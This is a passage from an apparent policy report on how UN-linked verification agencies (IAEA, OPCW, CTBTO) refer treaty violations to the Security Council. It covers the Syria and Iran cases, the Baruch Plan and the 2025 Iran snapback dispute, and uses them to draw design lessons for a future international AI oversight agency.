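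| Council resolutions | Must consider any that relate to it and report back on request (Art. V) | Director-General takes them to the relevant organs and reports back (Art. VIII) | Executive Secretary takes them to the Commission and reports back (Art. V) |

The agreements are very similar, but their differences could matter in a crisis. All three let the agency withhold protected information, except when the UN requests it. The exception is widest for the IAEA, which must give the Council whatever it needs for its work on peace and security. The OPCW must cooperate only "in accordance with the provisions of the Convention". The Convention has a confidentiality annex, so the OPCW could argue more easily than the IAEA that its confidentiality rules still apply to the Council's requests.

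The clause on agenda items gives an agency a little more than Article 99, which leaves referral to the Secretary-General's discretion. If an agency proposes an item for the Council, the Secretary-General must bring it to the Council's attention, "in accordance with his authority". But unlike a referral under Article 99, this does not oblige the Council's president to call a meeting, and the Secretary-General has no deadline for passing the item on. An AI agency should ask for a deadline, perhaps of one day.

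Under the OPCW's agreement, when the Conference takes measures against a member under Article XII of the Convention, it can also instruct the Director-General to inform the Council and the General Assembly. The Council can therefore learn of a suspension, such as Syria's in 2021, without a formal referral.

### Article V of the test ban treaty

The Preparatory Commission's agreement has no clause on noncompliance because the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty reserves rulings on breaches for the organisation that will replace the Commission. Article V of the treaty (CTBTO, 2023) has the same four measures as the Chemical Weapons Convention but a looser referral clause. The Conference of the States Parties, or the Executive Council if the case is urgent, "may" bring the issue to the attention of "the United Nations".

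Under Article V of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, the Executive Council "may" refer an urgent case to the United Nations. According to an analysis published by the Federation of American Scientists, the negotiators gave the Executive Council this power to avoid delay. They expected a suspected explosion to go to the Security Council, but members could choose the General Assembly instead, or both. The choice might be useful if the suspected state could veto action in the Security Council, though the Assembly cannot order sanctions. The drawback is that "may" lets a reluctant majority do nothing without breaching the treaty. The Chemical Weapons Convention uses "shall" in its referral clause, limits the duty to grave cases, and names both the Security Council and the General Assembly.

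A referral would normally follow an on-site inspection. Any party can request one, using data from the treaty's monitoring network, its own technical sources such as satellites, or both. The Executive Council must decide within 96 hours, and at least 30 of its 51 members must vote in favour. A test ban inspection would therefore be much easier to block at the start than a challenge inspection under the chemical treaty. The inspectors send a progress report within 25 days of approval, and the inspection then continues unless a majority of all Council members votes to end it.

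The inspected state sees the draft inspection report before other governments. It has 48 hours to comment and to mark data that it considers unrelated to the inspection and wants kept inside the secretariat. The Director-General must accept the state's proposed changes "wherever possible" and attach its comments to the report. The report then goes to all the parties, and the Executive Council considers the same questions that the OPCW's Executive Council would consider after a challenge inspection.

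The NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026) still listed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty as not in force in April 2026, nearly thirty years after it opened for signature. The treaty cannot enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and China and the United States are among those that have not. It therefore has no Conference or Executive Council yet to order an inspection, find a breach or invoke Article V.

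The Preparatory Commission, which the signatories set up in November 1996, builds the monitoring network and runs it provisionally. CTBTO's *The Preparatory Commission and the United Nations conclude an agreement* puts the planned network at 337 facilities in some 89 countries and describes the Commission as "not part of the United Nations system". The Commission was the first preparatory body to conclude a relationship agreement with the UN, and it signed five months before the OPCW, which had already been inspecting chemical weapons for three years.

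If the network detects an explosion, the Commission can share the data with its members and supply information that the UN requests. It may also send UN organs "ad hoc" reports on its activities, which is perhaps broad enough to cover a detection but not a judgment on any state's conduct. The Security Council can act without such a judgment. It imposed sanctions within a week of North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006, although North Korea had never signed the treaty. But a nuclear explosion is unusually easy to recognise, and North Korea had announced the test. A preparatory commission for an AI treaty could start monitoring data centres before the treaty took effect, but its readings would need much more interpretation, and it would have no governing body with the authority to decide what they meant.

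### Removing Syria's stockpile

Resolution 2118 was the hardest test of the UN-OPCW agreement. The OPCW's inspectors knew how to verify chemical weapons, but they needed transport and protection in Syria, which was at war. The Council asked Secretary-General Ban Ki-moon to recommend how the UN could help. An advance team of 19 OPCW and 16 UN staff reached Damascus on 1 October 2013, four days after the resolution, and Syrian workers began destroying equipment under supervision on 6 October.

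In his reply, Ban proposed a joint mission of about 100 people (United Nations, *Letter dated 7 October 2013 from the Secretary-General*, 2013). The OPCW would lead on technical matters, while the UN would handle security, logistics and contacts with the government and the opposition. A Special Coordinator would report to both organisations, and each organisation would pay for its own staff and tasks. The Council took note of the joint mission on 11 October (United Nations, *Letter dated 11 October 2013 from the President of the Security Council*, 2013).

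The two organisations' relationship agreement lets the Secretary-General and the Director-General make supplementary arrangements, so the mission did not require a new treaty. They had concluded such an arrangement by the end of the month, and the mission formally began on 16 October under Sigrid Kaag, a Dutch UN official, according to The Trench's *Syria's CW declaration*. On 28 October Ban sent the Council the Director-General's first monthly report.

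Agreements with Syria took longer. The texts in the United Nations legal yearbook for 2014 show that on 6 January Syria accepted terms for Danish and Norwegian ships to collect the chemicals, a day after the two organisations proposed the terms. But it did not sign an agreement on the mission's legal status until 5 February, almost four months after Ban promised to seek one "as soon as possible".

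The last of some 1,300 tons of declared chemicals left Syria on 23 June 2014, after several missed deadlines (Barnes, 2014, *The Last of Assad's Known Chemical Weapons Are Now Out of Syria*). Kaag gave the Council her last briefing on 4 September, when 96 per cent of the declared stockpile had been destroyed (OPCW-UN Joint Mission, 2014, *Ninety-six percent of Syria's declared chemical weapons destroyed*). The mission, which could remove only what Syria had declared, closed at the end of the month.

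A second arrangement shows how quickly this channel can work. In the spring of 2014 the OPCW wanted to investigate reports of chlorine attacks and needed UN security and help reaching opposition-held areas. Its Director-General proposed terms on 2 May, and the UN accepted them on 5 May. Under the terms, neither organisation had to disclose anything that its own rules protected. Any classified material they exchanged was "for official use only" and remained subject to the rules of the organisation that had released it.

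### What an AI agency would have to protect

An AI agency's inspectors would come across secrets that rivals could use at once. The most valuable are a model's weights, the numbers produced in training that make the model work. Anyone who copies them and has enough computing power can run the model without paying to train it. Inspectors might also learn how a company trains its models or where its security is weak.

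Existing agreements were not written for such material. At most, they oblige "the United Nations" to protect confidential information, and they do not mention the fifteen governments that read reports to the Council. One of those governments may be the accused or its closest competitor. Council documents are also usually public. For example, the UN issued the October 2013 report on Syria as an official document, with translations.

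In December 2002, the Security Council's permanent members received Iraq's full weapons declaration, while the elected members received a copy without the passages that might help someone build a weapon. This made some sense for nuclear secrets because the permanent members already had nuclear weapons. The same arrangement would work badly for AI because China and the United States, both permanent members, have the most to gain from each other's secrets.

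It would be better to keep secrets out of the report altogether. To show that a company trained a forbidden model, an agency would mostly need to establish how much computing power the company used, when it used it, and what the model can do. It would rarely need to show anyone the weights. The accused state could have 48 hours to mark sensitive passages, as in the test ban treaty, but the agency should decide what is removed, or a violator could delete the evidence by calling it a trade secret. Outside experts cleared by the agency could check the technical details on its premises and tell the Council whether they support the finding. Some governments would still distrust a conclusion they could not check themselves, and a permanent member that wanted to veto could cite this as its reason.

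The agreement should protect confidential information from companies as well as governments. The IAEA's wording is a good model because it covers the confidence of "anyone from whom" the agency received information. The May 2014 rule that released material stays under the sender's restrictions would also help, if Council members accepted it before seeing any of the material.

A harder problem arises if the Security Council asks an AI agency for model weights. The agency's relationship agreement could exempt weights from the duty to supply information, although the IAEA's agreement has no such exemption for any category of secret. The exemption would cover an ordinary request, but it might not hold against a binding decision under Chapter VII, which the agency's members would have to carry out through the agency. The agency would be safer from such a demand if it never held a copy of the weights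 and its inspectors ran their tests on the developer's own machines.

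## What the Council has done with referrals, and whether referral to a deadlocked Council is worthwhile

A relationship agreement brings an agency's report to the Security Council, whose members decide what to do with it. Of the reports that the IAEA's Board has sent since 1991, only the one on Iran in 2006 led the Council to impose new sanctions. Russia and China oppose action on the latest report, also on Iran, so it is a useful test of whether a report is worth sending to a Council that is unlikely to act.

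### What followed each report

| State and date of report | The Council's response |
|---|---|
| Iraq, July 1991 | Resolution 707 in August condemned the breach and demanded full disclosure |
| Romania, 1992 | None |
| North Korea, April 1993 | Resolution 825 in May called on it to stay in the NPT and honour its safeguards agreement |
| North Korea, February 2003 | Closed talks in April; no resolution until July 2006 |
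| Libya, March 2004 | A presidential statement in April welcomed its decision to disarm |
| Iran, February 2006 | A presidential statement in March, a binding demand in July, and sanctions from December |
| Syria, June 2011 | Closed talks in July; no statement or resolution |
| Iran, September 2026 | A public meeting on 27 October; no statement or resolution |

A presidential statement is a text that all fifteen members agree on and the Council's president issues. It carries less weight than a resolution.

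Three of these cases needed little from the Council. Iraq was already under a trade embargo and a disarmament order after its invasion of Kuwait, so the Board's report added a violation to a case the Council was already handling. Romania's new government had itself disclosed the secret nuclear work done under Ceaușescu. Libya had given up its weapons programmes in December 2003, and the Board reported its case to the Council for information only.

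North Korea was a harder case. In March 1993, after the agency demanded access to two sites where it suspected hidden nuclear waste, the government announced that it would leave the NPT in three months. In Resolution 825, the Council asked North Korea to reconsider and encouraged other governments to help find a solution, but threatened no penalty. China, which had voted in the Board against reporting North Korea to the Council, abstained. After direct talks with the United States, North Korea suspended its withdrawal a day before it was due to take effect. The resolution gave those talks some international backing, but what the United States offered probably mattered more.

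Ten years later the Council did less about a worse breach. North Korea had expelled the inspectors in December 2002 and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the NPT after all. Council members discussed the Board's second report in private and issued nothing, largely because China opposed pressuring its neighbour. They did not adopt a resolution until July 2006, after North Korea test-fired several missiles. They imposed sanctions over its nuclear weapons that October, days after its first nuclear test.

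The Council treated Iran very differently. In July 2006, it adopted Resolution 1696, which used Article 40 of the UN Charter to demand that Iran suspend uranium enrichment within a month. When Iran refused, the Council banned the supply of sensitive nuclear and missile goods and froze the assets of people and companies in the programme. By June 2010 it had adopted six resolutions, the last of which also barred Iran from work on ballistic missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. Iran did not comply with most of their provisions, according to the Congressional Research Service, and began to limit its programme only under an interim deal in November 2013. The prospect of sanctions relief gave Iran a reason to bargain, but even with all five permanent members in agreement, the sanctions took seven years to produce a deal.

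In 2011 the IAEA Board reported Syria to the Security Council over a building that Israel had bombed in 2007 and that the agency judged very likely to have been an undeclared reactor. Russia and China voted against the report on the Board, and in the Council they saw little reason to act on a building that no longer existed.

### Iran's case in the autumn of 2026

The day after the Board's vote of 9 September, Russia and China opposed an effort to revive the Council committee that oversees sanctions on Iran (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*). A week later they vetoed an American draft resolution that would have kept a panel of experts monitoring those sanctions for another year. Eleven members voted for it, and Pakistan and Somalia abstained.

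That veto did not lift any sanctions. Newsday's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts* (2026) explains that the older UN sanctions had returned in September 2025 under the snapback procedure and still freeze Iranian assets and ban arms deals. Russia disputes their validity. The panel had been established but never staffed, because the Council had not approved the members Guterres proposed.

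The Council met on 27 October to discuss the Board's report. Bahrain, Denmark, France, Latvia, the United Kingdom and the United States had requested the meeting, and Russia and China tried and failed to block it, according to the Free Press Journal's *Iran Has Not Rebuilt Nuclear Sites Hit By US-Israel Strikes* (2026). Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's Director General, told the Council that the agency still could not verify Iran's stockpile of highly enriched uranium, which it had put at 440.9 kilograms before the attacks of June 2025. The uranium is enriched to 60 per cent, and weapons typically use about 90 per cent. Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) reports that Grossi asked for access to all relevant sites and material, which he called "Iran's legal obligation".

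Iran's delegate replied that the meeting showed a double standard "in which the aggressor is shielded with impunity", according to nuclear-news' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026). Russia denied that the meeting was lawful and China criticised American policy, according to *China slams US policy on Iran* (2026) from the Iranian state media outlet PressTV. The members adopted nothing, and there is no public sign that the Council had acted on the report by early December.

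### The same clause with different results

The IAEA Board used Article XII.C of the Statute, with the same wording, against Iran in both 2006 and 2026. Between those years, the positions of the Council's permanent members changed. In January 2006 the foreign ministers of all five and Germany agreed in London that the Board should report Iran. Russia and China then voted for the report in the Board and for each of the sanctions resolutions in the Council, but in 2026 they opposed the report.

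Much else had also changed, so this is not a clean experiment. The United States had left the 2015 nuclear deal and had twice gone to war with Iran, so Russia and China could present their opposition as defending the victim. The main UN sanctions were also back in force, so the Council had less to add. Even a united Council might have done little more than demand access in response to the 2026 report.

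North Korea's case supports the same conclusion. The Board's 2003 report produced nothing while China was opposed. An undeniable nuclear explosion changed China's vote in 2006, and the Council imposed sanctions without waiting for a new report. A report was therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for sanctions.

In 2006, the clause did help governments that were close to agreement act together. Russia and China had preferred to keep Iran's case with the agency, and the Board's finding gave them a technical reason to support sanctions, which an American complaint would not have done. An AI agency may depend on this effect more than the IAEA does, since other governments may have only its word that a forbidden training run took place.

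### What a report can achieve without Council action

Supporters of referral can first argue that it can secure a hearing, since the October meeting took place over the objections of two permanent members. UN Transcripts' *Non-proliferation* records that in July 2026 the Council had likewise voted to discuss Iran's nuclear programme, by 11 votes to 2 with 2 abstentions. But a referral does not guarantee a public hearing. Members chose to discuss North Korea in 2003 and Syria in 2011 in private, so the accused did not have to answer and outsiders could not listen. In 2026 six governments wanted the Iranian case heard in public and had the votes to insist on it.

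A hearing also puts the agency's findings on record in front of both sides. In his October briefing, Grossi insisted that Iran meet its obligations, but he also said that inspectors had seen no attempt since June 2025 to repair the bombed facilities. That was awkward for the American government, which had justified its war by the danger of an Iranian bomb. An accusing government would have had little reason to volunteer this. Still, the Council was already receiving the agency's quarterly reports on Iran, so the referral added more publicity than information. It also could not fill the gap left by the missing inspections.

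As the expert panel's fate shows, a permanent member can limit the evidence the Council gathers itself. Russia and China could not keep the agency's report from the Council, but they could stop the Council from employing people to investigate who was breaking its sanctions. A Russian veto had ended a similar panel on North Korea in March 2024. Several governments then set up a monitoring team outside the UN, and Newsday mentions the same arrangement as a possibility for Iran. Such a team can publish evidence, but those it accuses can dismiss its findings as the work of their opponents more easily than they could dismiss a UN panel's.

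The evidence that referrals help governments justify their own sanctions is mixed. After 2010 the European Union and the United States went well beyond what the Council had ordered against Iran, and the European Union banned Iranian oil in January 2012, citing a critical IAEA report from the previous November. This is evidence for the value of an agency's findings, but weaker evidence for the value of referral to a deadlocked Council, because the Council had already imposed sanctions and the Board had not sent a new report under Article XII.C. In 2026 the United States announced sanctions on two Iranian companies on the day of the September veto, but as part of a campaign that began long before the Board's vote. The 2011 report on Syria did not lead to notable sanctions over the reactor either. The European and American sanctions of that year were mostly a response to the Syrian government's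 violence against protesters.

A referral may do little to embarrass the states that protect a violator. The September veto obliged the General Assembly to hold a debate, which it did on 1 October. China's delegate said that his country had voted to "uphold a correct sense of right and wrong" and blamed the United States for the impasse, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026). The European Union's delegate replied that no member should prevent the Council from functioning. China had to defend its vote in public but showed no discomfort, and less than four weeks later it tried to stop the October meeting as well.

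Close scrutiny of their own conduct may hurt a violator's protectors more than having to explain a vote. The American delegate said she was not surprised by the vetoes because the experts would have exposed forbidden dealings between Iran and its partners. She was speaking for the other side of the dispute, and Russia gave a legal reason for its vote. But if she was right, an AI agency's report would put more pressure on the protectors by also naming the suppliers of the violator's chips and computing power.

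### What a report can cost

Iran's foreign ministry predicted that the 2026 report would fail and only politicise the agency further, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). An accused government has an obvious interest in saying this, and the Board was divided over Iran and Syria long before September 2026. The choice of sponsors probably did more damage than the referral. The United States had bombed Iran's nuclear sites, then proposed the resolution reporting Iran for keeping inspectors away from them. If the agency's own finding had triggered a duty to report, the Board would not have had to adopt a text written by one of the combatants.

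The danger that the accused state will cut off access is better documented. In late 2003 Iran agreed to follow an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider rights to information and to sites that a state has not declared. Soon after the Board reported Iran to the Council in February 2006, Iran announced that it would stop following the protocol. In March 2007 it also stopped giving early notice of new nuclear facilities, and it used that decision to justify withholding design information on a reactor under construction at Arak. The agency lost some of its best tools for finding secret sites because of a referral that led to sanctions. If the Council had been deadlocked, the agency might have lost the same tools without any Council action against Iran.

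In the other cases, inspectors had mostly lost access before the report. North Korea expelled them weeks before the Board reported it in 2003. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors from Iran at the end of June 2025 for their safety, and Iran's parliament suspended cooperation by law that summer. Grossi said in October 2026 that the inspectors had been ready to return for months, according to Anadolu's *UAEA'dan, "İran’da zenginleştirilmiş uranyumu doğrulamak için nükleer tesislere erişim" çağrısı*. In July 2026, two months before the Board's vote, DiCarlo told the Council that the agency had reported no in-field verification under Iran's safeguards agreement (DiCarlo 2026, *USG DiCarlo urges constructive engagement towards peaceful resolution of Iran nuclear issue*).

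Iran responded to the September vote mostly with statements rather than new restrictions. Its ambassador in Vienna said Iran would cooperate "only to the extent that circumstances and safety permit" (Gulf News, *Move seen as symbolic as Russia, China poised to block new sanctions*). Two weeks later, President Masoud Pezeshkian said Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement (Arms Control Association). In October Grossi still described Iran's cooperation at the Bushehr power plant as constructive.

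Referring a state to a deadlocked Council is therefore riskiest when inspectors still have useful access that the state grants voluntarily, as Iran did in 2006, and carries little risk once the state has shut them out. This is another reason to make obstruction a trigger for referral, because a state that obstructs inspectors has already taken away much of the access that a report might endanger. For suspicions that inspectors can still investigate, an AI treaty could reduce the risk by making all inspection rights binding, so that a state would commit a further breach if it withdrew access.

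A failed referral might also show a violator that it has nothing to fear. Iran thanked Russia and China for the September veto, and the speaker of its parliament celebrated it as the end of what PressTV's *Russia, China veto rejects 'political abuse' of UNSC* (2026) calls a "unipolar order". North Korea tested a bomb three years after the Council failed to respond to its departure from the NPT. But it had decided to expel the inspectors and restart its reactor before the Board reported it, and no available evidence shows that the Council's inaction encouraged it further. A board that finds a breach and withholds it from the Council also signals impunity, perhaps more clearly, because even the body that found the breach has not insisted on a response.

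The worry that deadlock will discourage boards from making findings has the least support. The IAEA's Board found Iran in noncompliance in 2025 and reported it in 2026, although Russia and China had opposed both steps and were likely to use their vetoes. The Board had again stopped short of a referral in June 2026 (Ynet, *UN nuclear watchdog board demands urgent Iran cooperation and access*, 2026). Deadlock may have contributed to that delay, but the wish to leave room for diplomacy explains it at least as well. In the clearest case of reluctance, ElBaradei wanted to avoid a finding on Iran in 2005, when the Council was able to act and a finding could have serious consequences. Boards may therefore find it easier to report a state when they expect little to come of it.

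Another risk is that governments may use an agency's finding to justify force that the Council has not authorised. Israel attacked Iran the day after the Board's finding of June 2025, and Iran accused the agency of helping to prepare for the attack. Israel had evidently planned the operation well before the vote, so the finding did not cause the attack, but it did make it easier to justify. If the Council cannot act on a report about a dangerous AI project, a rival that fears the project may decide to act alone.

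### When the violator is a permanent member

Neither the IAEA nor the OPCW has ever reported a permanent member to the Security Council. The closest precedent involves judgments of the International Court of Justice. If a state does not carry out a judgment, Article 94 of the UN Charter allows the other party to take the matter to the Council, much as an agency would under a referral clause.

In 1986 Nicaragua asked the Security Council to enforce a judgment against the United States. The International Court of Justice had ruled that June that the United States broke international law by arming rebels against the Nicaraguan government and mining its harbours. The United States vetoed two resolutions calling on it to comply, in July and October, each supported by eleven members. The General Assembly then called for compliance by 94 votes to 3, with 47 abstentions. Nicaragua had an impartial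 judgment, a public hearing and majorities in both bodies, which is as much as any referral could provide. The United States never paid compensation, and in 1991 a new Nicaraguan government dropped the claim.

Governments have penalized permanent members without the Council. In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, with a military nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury, and the United Kingdom accused Russia. The Council met in public within days and adopted nothing. By the end of the month more than twenty governments had expelled over 150 Russian officials. They relied on British intelligence, because the OPCW did not confirm which poison was used until April and did not say who was responsible. An agency's finding on who was responsible might have persuaded governments that had less reason to trust the United Kingdom.

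Russia's invasion of Ukraine produced a much stronger response. Russia vetoed a draft resolution on 25 February 2022, but two days later the Council called an emergency session of the General Assembly by a procedural vote. On 2 March the Assembly voted 141 to 5 to demand that Russia withdraw. The United States, the European Union, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan meanwhile restricted exports of advanced chips to Russia. The restrictions did not stop the war, but they showed that a few suppliers can impose something close to a chip embargo without the Council.

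That method would be harder to use against either of the leading AI powers. The United States designs most of the advanced chips, and many of the other suppliers depend on it for defence. China has lived under American chip controls since 2022, so the threat of controls has already lost some of its force. Each would probably worry more about how the other would react to a breach. If an agency reported that one of them had trained a forbidden model, the other might declare itself free to do the same. That prospect could deter a breach. But after a breach, a public report without an agreed response could bring down the treaty, and the agency's governing body would know this when it voted.

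## Consequences that take effect without a new Council vote

A veto can stop sanctions only if the Security Council has to vote for them after the breach, so negotiators have tried to agree on penalties before any breach occurs. In 1946 the United States proposed to abolish the veto on punishing atomic violations, and the Soviet Union refused. In 2015 the Council kept the veto but arranged its future vote on Iran so that a veto would restore sanctions instead of blocking them. France, Germany and the United Kingdom used that arrangement in 2025, and Council members still disagree about whether it worked.

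### The Baruch Plan

Bernard Baruch, President Truman's representative, presented the American plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June 1946. Under the plan, an international authority would own or manage all dangerous atomic activities, and would license and inspect the rest. In his speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), Baruch listed five kinds of violation for which the treaty should fix penalties in advance, ranging from illegal possession of a bomb to wilful interference with the authority's work.

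Baruch accepted the veto in other matters, but on atomic energy he wanted "no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements". His main reason was speed, and he told the commission that "the bomb does not wait upon debate". A country starting from nothing might need several years to build a bomb. But once the authority had built plants around the world, a government that seized one might need only twelve months, or less if it had prepared in secret.

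On 30 December the commission voted ten to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, to approve a report that included the veto ban. The Australian Delegation, United Nations (1946), cabled home the objections of the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko. He argued that the report did not place atomic control within the Security Council's system, that its veto proposals amounted to revising the UN Charter, and that a ban on atomic weapons should come first.

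Gromyko had a good legal point, because the commission wanted to put the veto ban in a treaty, which could not override the Charter's voting rules. The political obstacle was probably greater. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only once the control system was working. Until then, the Soviet Union would have had neither a bomb nor a veto over atomic penalties, in a UN where most members sided with the United States. Wu (1972), in *The Baruch Plan*, a study for the US Congress, faults the American negotiators for paying too little attention to Soviet requirements. The commission reported a stalemate in May 1948, and the talks ended in November 1949, soon after the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

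### How snapback works

Resolution 2231 endorsed the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The other participants were the Council's five permanent members, Germany and the European Union. The resolution provided for the end of six earlier Council resolutions on Iran once the IAEA had confirmed Iran's first steps, but it also contained the snapback procedure for restoring them. According to the text in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), it has four steps:

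1. Notification. A state that takes part in the deal notifies the Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance".
2. Draft. Any Council member may submit a draft resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If no member does so within ten days, the Council's president must.
3. Vote. The Council votes on the draft within thirty days of the notification.
4. Default. If the Council has not adopted the draft, the old sanctions return at midnight Greenwich Mean Time after the thirtieth day.

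The notifying state can halt the process by telling the Council before the thirty-day deadline that the parties have resolved the issue, so the parties can also use that time to bargain.

| What happens in the Council | Ordinary proposal for sanctions | Snapback |
|---|---|---|
| A permanent member vetoes the draft | No sanctions | Sanctions return |
| The draft gets fewer than nine votes | No sanctions | Sanctions return |
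| The Council never votes | No sanctions | Sanctions return |
| The Council adopts the draft | Sanctions begin | Sanctions stay lifted |

France, the United Kingdom or the United States could thus restore the sanctions alone, by notifying the Council and then vetoing the draft. Germany could also notify the Council, but it had no veto, so it would have needed either a permanent member to veto the draft or fewer than nine members to vote for it. A Council president who sympathised with Iran could not prevent this by refusing to hold the vote, because the sanctions would return unless the Council adopted the draft.

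Snapback was possible partly because the sanctions already existed. The Council had adopted them between 2006 and 2010, so governments knew which goods to stop and whose assets to freeze. By contrast, when the Council promised measures against Syria in 2013, it did not specify any. Every permanent member had also agreed to snapback in advance, since the Council adopted Resolution 2231 unanimously, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). Russia and China gave up their power to block the return of sanctions, but they wanted the deal, the procedure was available for only ten years, and the sanctions would fall on Iran, not them.

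The drafters also reversed the default for nuclear trade with Iran, this time in favour of approval. If the joint commission that oversaw the deal recommended a sale, it went ahead unless the Council rejected it within five working days. Any permanent member could veto the rejection, so one government could not stop a recommended sale on its own.

### The notification of August 2025

The first attempt to use snapback failed because governments disagreed about who could start it. The United States had left the deal in 2018. In a letter circulated by the United Nations (2020), it argued that Resolution 2231 named it as a participant and gave it a fixed right to notify, which it kept after leaving. Most other Council members, including France and the United Kingdom, rejected that reading, and the sanctions did not return.

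France, Germany and the United Kingdom, which had stayed in the deal, notified the Council on 28 August 2025. Iran had been breaking the deal's limits since 2019, the year after the American withdrawal. The three governments offered to extend Resolution 2231 if Iran resumed cooperation with the IAEA, addressed concerns about its enriched uranium and returned to serious negotiations. Iran signed an agreement on inspections with the IAEA on 9 September, but the Europeans did not consider that enough.

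According to Security Council Report (2025), no member submitted a draft in the first ten days, so South Korea did so as the Council's president. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief* reports that in the 19 September vote, Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted to keep the sanctions lifted, nine members voted against, and Guyana and South Korea abstained. The draft fell five votes short, so nobody needed a veto to defeat it. But the reversed default probably decided the outcome, because Russia and China could have vetoed an ordinary sanctions resolution even if the same nine members had backed it.

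A week later Russia and China proposed extending Resolution 2231 by six months to leave time for diplomacy. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* reports that the vote had the same result, with four in favour, nine against and two abstentions. The deadline passed on the evening of 27 September in New York, and the UN Secretariat put the old sanctions list back on its website.

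### Was the notification valid?

Russia, China and Iran maintain that the sanctions never returned. One of their arguments, reported by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025), is that the three European governments bypassed the deal's own dispute mechanism, which allows 35 days to settle a disagreement. According to a letter circulated by the United Nations (2025), the process has to start with a referral of the issue, before anyone notifies the Council. Another argument is that the Europeans had no right to complain. Russia called them "chronic violators" of the deal and of Resolution 2231, and China blamed the crisis on the American withdrawal.

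They also argue that the resolution expired on 18 October 2025, because paragraph 8 ended it ten years after the deal's adoption. The Council was then to finish its consideration of Iran's nuclear programme and remove the item "Non-proliferation" from its agenda list. On this view, the Council no longer has any sanctions on Iran to enforce or any reason to meet about them.

The three European governments and the United States base their answer on the resolution's text. The British delegate argued that paragraph 11 requires only a notification. Paragraph 10 only "encourages" the participants to use the deal's own procedures first, and paragraph 9 cancels the expiry if the old sanctions have already returned. The three European governments had also opened the dispute procedure in January 2020. The companion website to The Procedure of the UN Security Council pointed out at the time that this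 step could eventually lead to a snapback vote.

The European reading fits the resolution better. The expiry argument depends on the other objections, because paragraph 8 took effect only if the notification was invalid. The resolution does not require the notifying state to have kept its own promises, though the objection that it broke them has political force after the United States left the deal and bombed Iran. The procedural objection is the strongest, because the deal treats a complaint to the Council as a last resort and more than five years passed between the Europeans' use of the dispute procedure and their notification. The Europeans can reply that Iran had ample time to settle the matter.

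According to the United Nations' *Security Council Warned Iran Nuclear Stalemate Is Creating Oversight Vacuum*, the UN Secretariat holds that the sanctions returned on 27 September. Russia calls that position "erroneous and unlawful". Resolution 2231 gives no court or official the authority to settle such a disagreement, so each government has followed its own view.

### Sanctions without monitors

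The dispute soon spread to the Council's daily business. In March 2026 the United States held the presidency and scheduled a briefing on the committee that oversees the sanctions. According to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2026), China and Russia blocked the month's programme of work, and Russia demanded a vote on the meeting's agenda. The veto does not apply to agendas, so Russia lost by 11 votes to 2, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. The Council voted again in June and July, with the same result.

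Russia and China had more success inside the committee, which works by consensus, so any of its fifteen members can block a decision. By June 2026 the committee had not met for nine months, and the Council had not agreed on a chair. China and Russia had blocked an American update to the sanctions list, the committee's own report and the appointment of eight experts. The committee did consider 13 requests for exemptions from the asset freeze and raised no objection. Each time, China and Russia wrote that they did not consider themselves bound by the sanctions.

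The panel of experts was weaker still. Snapback had revived it with a mandate that ran out on 26 September 2026, according to Anadolu's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly* explains that the committee, by contrast, has no fixed term. Keeping the panel required a new Council resolution, which any permanent member could veto, and Russia and China did so on 17 September. The sanctions survived because they did not need renewal.

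Liberia had suggested in June that the UN Secretariat report on the sanctions until members settled their dispute. After the veto, the United States told the Council that it would focus on finding a chair for the committee and updating the list. By 1 October it was also seeking a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions (Massoud 2026, *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*).

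The lack of monitors matters because the permanent members accuse one another of breaking the rules. VOA, the US government's broadcaster, reported a US accusation that Russia gave Iran attack helicopters in January 2026 in violation of the restored arms embargo. The United States is not a neutral source, and the Council has no experts of its own to check the claim. The European Union restored its own sanctions on Iran within two days of the deadline. Snapback gave willing governments a legal basis to act, but it did not make Russia or China cooperate.

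It did not bring Iran back into compliance either. Resolution 2231 records Iran's warning that it would treat the return of sanctions as grounds to stop carrying out the deal. Iran had already abandoned most of the limits by 2025, so the Europeans risked little. The same step could do more harm than good against a state that was still keeping most of its promises.

### A reversed default for AI

An AI agreement would start without any sanctions to restore, so the Council would have to adopt sanctions in advance and suspend them. When the treaty took effect, the Council could pass a resolution banning exports of advanced chips to any state the AI agency found noncompliant. The ban would begin a fixed number of days after the finding unless the Council voted to stop it. The resolution would need to specify which chips and services it covered.

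The trigger would need more protection than the one in Resolution 2231. If one government's belief were enough, China and the United States could each bring sanctions on the other at will and then veto any relief. A finding by the agency's governing body would be safer, provided that no single member could block it. The 2025 dispute also gives drafters some specific questions to answer in the text:

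- Must the parties finish a consultation procedure first, and when does it end?
- Can a state that has left the agreement, or broken it, start the process?
- Who rules on a claim that the trigger was invalid, and do the sanctions apply in the meantime?

Monitors should keep their mandate as long as the sanctions last. The Secretary-General could appoint them without the committee's approval, which would remove the obstacle that left the Iran panel without members for a year.

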